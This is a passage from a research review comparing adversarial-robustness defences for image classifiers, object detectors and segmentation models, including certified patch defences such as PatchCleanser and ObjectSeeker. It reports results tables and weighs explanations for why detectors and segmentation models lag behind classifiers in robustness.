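2. If "plane" is a minority prediction, its mask has left some of the patch visible. One of the second masks hides the patch, and that pair gives "bird". The two-mask predictions therefore disagree, and PatchCleanser discards "plane".
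3. If "bird" is a minority prediction, the mask that hides the patch gives "bird" with every second mask, so PatchCleanser returns it. If "bird" is the majority, PatchCleanser discards every wrong minority label and returns "bird" at the end.

The argument doesn't depend on what the patch contains, so it holds for any attacker who keeps to the stated size. To certify a test image, an evaluator runs the classifier on all 666 combinations of one or two masks and checks each answer against the true label. This gives a guaranteed accuracy for the test set, but a user can't use the same check to find out whether a new image is safe, because nobody has its true label.

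The table shows results for a vision transformer and one square patch placed anywhere in the image. The last column gives the highest certified accuracy of any earlier defence in the comparison.

| Dataset | Patch area | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Best earlier certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.1 | 66.4 | 32.3 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9 | 62.1 | 26.0 |
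| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8 | 59.0 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 99.0 | 94.3 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7 | 89.1 | 60.0 |

The same transformer without the defence has a clean accuracy of 84.8% on ImageNet, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even against a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, the defended model's certified accuracy is 20.5%.

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size and shape in advance, and the guarantee fails if the patch is larger. Certified accuracy falls when the defender assumes less about the attacker. On 500 ImageNet images, it was 68.2% for a 1% square and 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of up to that area. It was 63.2% for a single 2% square and 45.8% for two 1% squares. Classifying an image took about 0.67 seconds. A faster version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy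 was 44.3%.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for single-label classifiers. The paper extends PatchCleanser's double masking to multi-label classifiers, which identify several kinds of object in an image but don't locate them.

### Alarms and half-images for detectors

Double masking relies on the correct answer staying the same wherever the masks are placed. In detection, a mask that hides a pedestrian also removes a box from the correct output, so predictions can disagree even on a clean image.

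*DetectorGuard* (2021), the first provable defence for detectors against patches that hide objects, uses a robust image classifier to check the detector. The classifier estimates where the objects are, and if the detector's boxes don't account for them, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. For a certified object, it guarantees that a patch can't make the object disappear without setting off the alarm. It doesn't guarantee that the object's label is correct, and an attacker can still disable the system by triggering constant alarms.

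*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is designed to find the object without raising an alarm. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides, which makes 120 masked images in total. Any line that doesn't cross the patch gives one masked image without the patch. The defender doesn't need to estimate the patch's size or shape, although an evaluator has to specify them to compute a certificate.

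ObjectSeeker then pools the boxes from the masked images with those from the full image. It drops a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it, and merges the remaining boxes that overlap strongly. A true object with box $b$ is certified if, for every allowed patch position, some masked image without the patch yields a box $b_m$ of the right class with

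$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

where $|\cdot|$ is the area and $b_m \setminus b$ is the part of the detected box that lies outside the object. The final output then always contains a box of the right class that covers more than a share $T$ of the object.

If the detector still finds the left half of a 100-by-100-pixel object when the right half is black, the resulting box has an area of 5,000 pixels, all inside the object, so the left-hand side of the inequality is 0.3. An attacker might create a box in the full image that makes ObjectSeeker drop this box, but the attacker's box would have to cover more than 60% of it, and therefore more than 30% of the object. Merging can't reduce that coverage, because it can only make a box larger.

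In their main tests, Xiang and colleagues set $T$ to 0, so any overlap with the object is enough. The certificate also sets no upper limit on the size of the box. A box labelled "person" around the whole picture would count as finding every person in it, though almost none of these matches would count under AP50. The certificate does not cover false alarms either, and ObjectSeeker probably makes it easier for an attacker to fabricate objects because it pools boxes from 120 extra images.

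The next table gives certified recall, the share of all true objects that are certified, against one square patch covering 1% of the image. Xiang and colleagues set the detector, the YOLO variant YOLOR, to find 80% of objects on clean VOC images and 60% on clean COCO images. A patch counts as "far" if it is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object, and as "on" if it overlaps the object's box.

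| Dataset | Defence | Clean AP50 (%) | Far (%) | Near (%) | On (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, any label | 93.2 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, right label | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, any label | 69.8 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, right label | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

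Both defences keep clean AP50 within about 1.5 points of the undefended detector's, but DetectorGuard raises a false alarm on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images.

An attacker who can put the patch anywhere will put it on the object. Xiang and colleagues found that the certified recall against such an attacker equals the figure in the last column. On VOC, ObjectSeeker therefore certifies the presence and label of fewer than a quarter of the objects that the detector finds in clean images. Against a patch of the same relative size, PatchCleanser certifies nearly four fifths of the ImageNet images that it classifies correctly.

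Some of this difference comes from the task. On a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, a 1% patch measures about 55 by 55 pixels and can cover a small object completely, making it impossible to detect. The main object in an ImageNet picture is usually much larger. When the patch must stay far from the object, ObjectSeeker certifies about three quarters of the VOC objects that the detector normally finds, though even then it guarantees much less than a correct box.

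Enlarging a near or far patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changed certified recall. Splitting the patch in two lowered it more. With two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall on 200 VOC images was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for near patches and 5.1% for patches on the object. The method is also slow. Wu and colleagues found that it took almost 97 times as long to run as the undefended detector.

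### AdROD and ARMOR

Two defences from 2026 give up the guarantee and try to stop patches on the object itself, where ObjectSeeker is weakest. AdROD protects the cameras of self-driving cars by changing the detector for every video frame. A small network turns random numbers into slight changes to the weights of a standard YOLO detector, producing ten different detectors. Each one also receives its own version of the image, with the pixels scrambled within 4-by-4 blocks. Wu and colleagues train the system on ordinary images only, so it doesn't learn what any particular patch looks like.

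A patch that hides an object from some of the ten detectors often fails on others. AdROD therefore keeps all high-confidence boxes, adds the ten low-confidence boxes that the detectors disagree about most, and combines these with the standard detector's output. Running the whole system on every frame limits a car's onboard computer to 5.4 frames per second. A second version, AdROD-II, runs the standard detector alone until an object it has been tracking suddenly vanishes for three frames. This is much faster, but it does not protect an object the standard detector has never detected.

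Wu and colleagues compared the first version with detectors adversarially trained on patches. The table gives the share of images in which the attack succeeded, meaning the detector missed, mislabelled or badly misplaced the patched object.

| Patched object | No defence (%) | Trained on stop-sign patches (%) | AdROD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
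| Car, fixed patch | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 64.6 | 8.8 |

Adversarial training worked as well as AdROD on stop signs but did not protect the detection of people. In these comparisons, both the patch and the object differ from those in training, so either could explain the result. In another test, Wu and colleagues kept the stop sign but replaced the solid patch with a semi-transparent pattern over the whole sign. When the pattern was faint, AdROD did better than the detector trained on stop-sign patches. A detector trained on patched people did even worse, since neither the object nor the kind of attack matched its training.

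Defences that look for the patch and remove it had a similar weakness. One of them, SAC, cut the success rate of the square patch on people from 58.7% to 12.4% but made no difference to any of the four stop-sign attacks.

With a printed patch on a real stop sign, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD and 5.8% against AdROD-II. In an independent vehicle test with a wider camera view, where the sign looked smaller, the rates were 22% to 35%, compared with 72% to 76% without a defence. In a driving simulator, a car with either version never missed a patched stop sign at speeds up to 35 km/h.

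The attacks in the table were designed against the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues also tried attackers who knew everything about AdROD except its random numbers, and the best of them raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%. That attacker optimised the patch against only two sampled detectors. Ten should represent the defence better, but using ten lowered the success rate to between 15.3% and 18.4% and also made the patches much less effective against the undefended detector. This suggests that the optimisation was failing, so a stronger attack might do considerably more damage, as stronger attacks did against earlier randomised classifiers.

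In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) address a shortage of labelled images, with only 780 available to train a detector that finds cars from above. They first fine-tune the detector on these images. Then they black out everything outside the labelled boxes and paste patches of random colours onto the cars, so that the detector has to recognise a car from whatever parts remain visible. Finally, they add the full images back, because a detector trained only on black backgrounds reports many cars that aren't there. The method doesn't require computing attacks during training.

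The main measure is the detector's average confidence on real cars, and a detection normally requires confidence above 0.50. ARMOR's average was 0.92 on clean images, 0.73 under a patch designed against the undefended detector, and 0.62 under one designed against ARMOR. The other defences in the comparison scored 0.31 to 0.48 under the first kind of patch and 0.14 to 0.30 under the second. With printed patches on real car roofs, ARMOR scored 0.75 and an ordinary fine-tuned detector scored 0.38.

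ARMOR's advantage is smaller when measured by average precision. The ordinary fine-tuned detector had a confidence of 0.14 under a patch designed against it, but its average precision was 0.95, close to ARMOR's 0.97. It still ranked the patched cars above almost everything else in the image, so a lower confidence threshold would have recovered most of them. ARMOR's advantage therefore depends largely on keeping the threshold at 0.50. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack, the most effective version lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below that threshold.

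### Patch defences under small perturbations

The proofs for PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker hold only if at least one masked image contains no altered pixels. A small perturbation spread over the whole picture leaves no such image, so the certificates don't apply. Both defences also run ordinary networks, which have almost no robustness at the usual perturbation budgets. If a perturbation made the classifier give the same wrong label under all 36 masks, PatchCleanser would return that label because the predictions agree.

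AdROD and ARMOR may resist small perturbations to some extent, but their developers didn't test this. Both groups assume that the attacker can't alter the camera's image data directly.

Robustness to small perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to patches. The ℓ2 radii of smoothing certificates are far too small to cover a high-contrast patch of 32 by 32 pixels. Wang and colleagues tested the median smoothing of Chiang and colleagues on their aerial images. The detector's confidence was 0.91 on clean images and 0.46 when the cars carried unoptimised patches of random colours. They also tried fine-tuning with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training, which was unstable and gave poor results in every setting. The training set was too small for this result to show much about how a well-trained robust detector would cope with patches.

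## Explanations of the gap tested against the evidence

The table shows each model's score under attack divided by its score on clean images, a simple measure of how far detectors and segmentation models lag behind classifiers. It covers some of the most robust models described so far, all attacked with small ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Model and dataset | Score | Budget | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Ratio (%) |
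|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 8/255 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 76 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 | 57 |
| Classifier, ImageNet | Accuracy | 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 | 76 |
| Detector, COCO | AP50 | 4/255 | 56.5 | 33.3 | 59 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | Class-wise mIoU | 4/255 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 54 |
| Segmentation, VOC | Pixel accuracy | 4/255 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 96 |
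| Segmentation, VOC | Class-wise mIoU | 4/255 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 86 |
| Segmentation, VOC | Class-wise mIoU | 8/255 | 75.2 | 34.6 | 46 |
| Segmentation, VOC | Image-wise mIoU, objects only | 8/255 | 42.29 | 7.31 | 17 |

These ratios don't show a consistent gap. All four VOC rows describe the same model, the UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained from a robust backbone, yet they include both the highest ratio (96%) and the lowest (17%), depending on the score and the budget.

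The attacks also differ. The classifiers were tested with AutoAttack or something stronger, but the detector, Li and colleagues' redesigned Faster R-CNN, was tested with only 20 steps of PGD aimed at its classification loss. The segmentation models were tested with SEA or, in the last row, the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues. A longer attack would probably lower the detector's ratio.

The ratio of a model's score under attack to its clean score also makes models that do badly on clean images look more robust. In the tests by Halmosi and colleagues, the UPerNet and a PSPNet trained only on attacked images both had an image-wise mIoU of about 13% under attack. The PSPNet's ratio was 37% and the UPerNet's 18%, but only because the PSPNet's clean score was half as high.

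Dividing by an ordinary model's clean score avoids this problem. The CIFAR-10 classifier's ratio then falls by only one point, to 75%, and the VOC model's class-wise ratio at 4/255 falls from 86% to 84%. For a COCO Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50 backbone, the ratio falls from 52% to 41%. Much of the performance this detector loses compared with an ordinary one is therefore lost even on clean images.

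### The same backbones in both tasks

The closest matched comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who used two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers as backbones for the same kind of detector.

| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Clean AP50 in Faster R-CNN (%) | Attacked AP50 in Faster R-CNN (%) | AP50 ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 49.3 | 25.5 | 52 |
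| ConvNeXt-T | 48.8 | 55.4 | 32.4 | 58 |

Detectors built on the more robust classifier were also more robust. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under attack is 34% higher than ResNet-50's, and using it instead of ResNet-50 raised AP50 under attack by 27% for Faster R-CNN, 26% for FCOS and 16% for DN-DETR.

Nearly half of the Faster R-CNN's 6.9-point gain comes from better detection in general. If the ConvNeXt-T version had kept only 52% of its clean AP50, as the ResNet-50 version did, it would have scored 28.7% under attack, still 3.2 points above the ResNet-50 version. The other 3.7 points come from keeping a larger share of the clean score.

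The 16.4-point gap between 48.8 and 32.4 doesn't measure how much robustness is lost in moving from classification to detection, because the two scores have different scales. An ordinary Faster R-CNN has an AP50 of only 62.2% on clean images, and AP50 penalises false alarms and misplaced boxes, which a classifier can't produce. The backbones also changed between the two measurements, because the detectors went through further adversarial training. A better test would give the detector the true boxes and count how often it classifies the objects correctly under attack.

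### Are structured tasks intrinsically harder?

One explanation is that robustness is harder to achieve when the output has many parts, because an attacker can succeed by breaking any one of them. Matyasko and colleagues argue this for segmentation, where a defence must keep the predictions for all pixels stable under every allowed perturbation. If they are right, a gap between classification and segmentation should remain even with equally good data, training and tests for both.

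The same paper also says that segmentation models are harder to attack, because the attacker has to change the predicted labels of all the pixels at once. This is compatible with the claim that a defender must protect every pixel only because the two claims define success differently. An attack that changes half of the labels meets neither the attacker's goal nor the defender's. Pixel accuracy and mIoU give partial credit, so the argument that a defender must protect every pixel does little to explain these scores.

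Researchers have also argued that the structure of the output makes segmentation models more robust than classifiers. According to Matyasko and colleagues, early attacks on segmentation models were so weak that people mistakenly believed these models were inherently more robust. Stronger attacks later showed that they were about as vulnerable as classifiers.

Some evidence points to an intrinsic difficulty. A proof shows that if an object is faint enough, no detector can be robust on the scene both with and without it, but nobody has measured how common such objects are in real photographs. In experiments by Li and colleagues, attacks reduced detection scores proportionally more for small objects than for large ones. This could have another cause, since detectors are worse at finding small objects even without an attack.

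The CIFAR-100 result in the first table counts against this explanation. The CIFAR-100 classifier gives only one label per image, but its ratio is 57%, about the same as for the COCO detector and the ADE20K segmentation model. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, while CIFAR-100 has 100, COCO has 80 and ADE20K has 150. A large number of classes may therefore explain part of what seems to be an effect of structured outputs. The three detectors that Li and colleagues compared also had nearly the same AP50 under attack when they used the same backbone, although they build their lists of boxes in very different ways. If producing the list were the main difficulty, the choice of method should have mattered more.

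### Did reliable tests come too late?

Researchers can't improve robustness steadily if they can't tell which defences work. AutoAttack provided a reliable test for classifiers in 2020. SEA did the same for segmentation in 2023, and detectors still have no equivalent. If the delay in developing reliable tests explains the gap, defences published before those tests should often fail them, and progress should speed up once the tests are available.

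The first prediction holds for DDC-AT and RobustDet, which both lost nearly all their apparent robustness under stronger attacks. Segmentation models that stayed robust under SEA did appear, but in the same paper that introduced SEA. Croce and colleagues trained them with ordinary PGD and the cross-entropy loss, so the new attacks confirmed that the models were robust but did not help make them so.

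A more recent attack suggests that tests of segmentation models are beginning to converge. TsallisPGD, by Matyasko and colleagues, replaces the cross-entropy of each pixel with

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This multiplies the gradient of the cross-entropy by $p^{1-q}$. At $q = -2$ the factor is $p^3$, so a pixel with $p = 0.9$ keeps 73% of its influence and one with $p = 0.01$ keeps a millionth. As $q$ rises to 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The attack moves $q$ from −2 to 1 over 300 steps, concentrating first on pixels that the model labels correctly with high confidence.

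On average, this was the strongest single attack in a comparison of six. The next table shows its effect on the robust VOC model at 8/255, alongside SEA's earlier result.

| Attack | Pixel accuracy (%) | Class-wise mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 77.2 | 45.8 |
| TsallisPGD | 72.8 | 39.0 |
| Several attacks with fixed $q$, combined | 71.2 | 36.3 |
| SEA | 71.7 | 34.6 |

Three years after SEA, the new attacks lowered pixel accuracy by only another half point and did not lower mIoU further. This is encouraging, but SEA and TsallisPGD both use Auto-PGD with a shrinking budget, so they may miss the same weaknesses.

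The history of classifiers counts against the idea that the gap exists mainly because reliable tests arrived late. Mądry and colleagues introduced PGD training three years before AutoAttack, and it held up under the later test. For other classifier defences, AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original publications reported in almost every case, according to the RobustBench paper by Croce and colleagues. Even now, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness tests in general as often inconsistent and unreliable, because researchers use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation.

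Li and colleagues exposed RobustDet's weakness with an existing attack, PGD, using a smaller step size as the AutoAttack paper had advised. That paper was already two years old when RobustDet appeared, but detection researchers had not applied its advice.

New defences carry the same risk. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains segmentation models on an attack that starts with sensitive pixels and spreads to those with higher confidence. It reports better robustness than existing methods, but the papers that introduced DDC-AT and RobustDet also reported such improvements.

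### Expensive training and scarce data

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and needs more data. Detectors and segmentation models usually process larger images than classifiers do, and labelling boxes or pixels by hand takes longer than naming one object. If these demands contribute to the gap, researchers should be able to close part of it by reusing robustness learned on a task that needs less computation and labelling.

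In segmentation, robust backbones reduced the training needed for a given level of robustness to about a sixth on VOC. In detection, they helped more on the smaller dataset, as expected if a shortage of data explains the gap. Li and colleagues' recipe raised a Faster R-CNN's AP50 under attack by 69% on VOC and by 37% on COCO, which has about seven times as many training images. This comparison is only suggestive because the attack budgets were 8/255 for VOC and 4/255 for COCO.

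Computation alone doesn't explain the detectors' results, because ten times as much training did not make up for an ordinary backbone. The number of images can't be the whole explanation either, because COCO has more than twice as many training images as CIFAR-10. (They are also much larger and more varied, so each class and type of scene may still have too few.)

A robust backbone brings both more images and more computation, so these experiments can't separate the two. Training a detector or segmentation model directly on more images would be a better test of the data explanation. Generated images raised the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network by about nine points. Croce and colleagues suggest that unlabelled and synthetic images might help segmentation too, but they did not try them. One obstacle is that these tasks need more detailed labels. A developer can ask an image generator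 for a dog and use "dog" as the label, but a street scene needs a box around every object for detection, or a class for every pixel for segmentation.

Adversarial training is computationally demanding for classifiers as well. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares more than twenty faster forms of adversarial training, describes the extra computation as prohibitive for large-scale applications. For structured outputs, computational demands limit testing as well as training. Halmosi and colleagues did not determine how many attacked images a training batch needs, mainly because trying more combinations would have taken too much computation.

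### Benchmarks and public models

A shared benchmark can expose weak defences early, and a public collection of models gives other researchers a starting point. Classification had both by 2021, when RobustBench listed more than 120 evaluated models and offered more than 80 for download. For detection and segmentation, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) describes its tools as the first to test both adversarial robustness and resistance to ordinary disturbances in a unified way. It evaluates 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors.

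Far more robust models are available for classification than for segmentation. Bunzel found 186 robust classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026. When Halmosi and colleagues re-tested 22 adversarially trained segmentation models in 2024, they had to train 12 themselves. Of the ten public models, eight kept almost no accuracy under attack, and the two that stayed partly robust both came from Croce and colleagues. Neither study covered every model, and Croce and colleagues released other robust ones, but the difference is too large for these omissions to matter much.

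Missing models and software have also slowed research on detectors. Nguyen and colleagues say few studies compare attacks because many researchers never released their code, and much of the released code depends on incompatible software. This makes it hard to run different attacks on the same detector.

RobustBench can't explain how classifiers got ahead, however, because much of their progress came before it. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.87% in 2020, the year before the RobustBench paper appeared at a conference, and it has risen by only about nine percentage points since. A leaderboard also doesn't settle which methods work. *FastAT Benchmark* reports that studies of fast adversarial training are hard to compare because they use different architectures, training settings and extra data.

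The public collections eventually helped detection and segmentation by supplying robust backbones. Dozens of robust classifiers were available by 2021, but the two papers that showed how much these models help detection and segmentation appeared in 2023. Li and colleagues believe they were the first to show that a robust backbone matters for the robustness of later tasks. The delay suggests that researchers paid little attention to the problem, even when they had the means to make progress.

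It is too early to tell whether the 2025 benchmark *SemSegBench & DetecBench* will speed up research, and it has limits as a test of defences. It uses at most 20 attack steps, compared with 300 in each SEA run. For detectors it includes only PGD and a close relative, so that the same attacks work on every architecture. Its developers acknowledge that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection. They mainly wanted to compare models, for which a weaker attack may be enough, but an adversarially trained detector could still look more robust in this benchmark than it is.

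### Did research on patches take the effort?

Detectors are used in cars and surveillance cameras, where a printed patch is a more realistic threat than a small perturbation to every pixel. Researchers may therefore have focused on patches and neglected small perturbations. If so, most research on detector robustness should concern patches, and patch defences should be more advanced for detectors than for classifiers.

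There is little direct evidence on where the effort went. Nguyen and colleagues list four earlier studies that evaluated attacks on detectors, and two of them concern patches. A third covered 13 attacks, but only two were designed for detectors and the rest came from image classification. Four studies are far too few to measure how researchers divided their time, and these four evaluated attacks, not defences.

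Patch defences are less advanced for detectors than for classifiers. ObjectSeeker certifies a much smaller share of objects than PatchCleanser does of whole images. The tasks differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that detection researchers put less work into patches, but it is some evidence against the idea that they spent most of their effort on them.

The evidence that detection and segmentation have generally received less attention is somewhat better. Nguyen and colleagues describe research on attacks against detectors as relatively limited, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* says that most work on reliability concerns classification. Researchers have an incentive to describe their own topic as neglected, but the small number of robust public models supports the claim. Croce and colleagues could name only two earlier papers that trained supposedly robust segmentation models.

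Lack of attention to robustness matters more because robustness doesn't seem to improve as a by-product of better models. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, detectors with higher clean scores were not reliably more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Nearly all the segmentation models failed completely under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, however well they did on clean images, though better segmentation models tended to be more robust to ℓ2 attacks.

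A focus on patches would not explain why segmentation lags behind, even if it had drawn detection researchers away from small perturbations. In segmentation, DDC-AT, SegPGD training and the models of Croce and colleagues were all meant to resist small ℓ∞ perturbations, and most of the models still failed.
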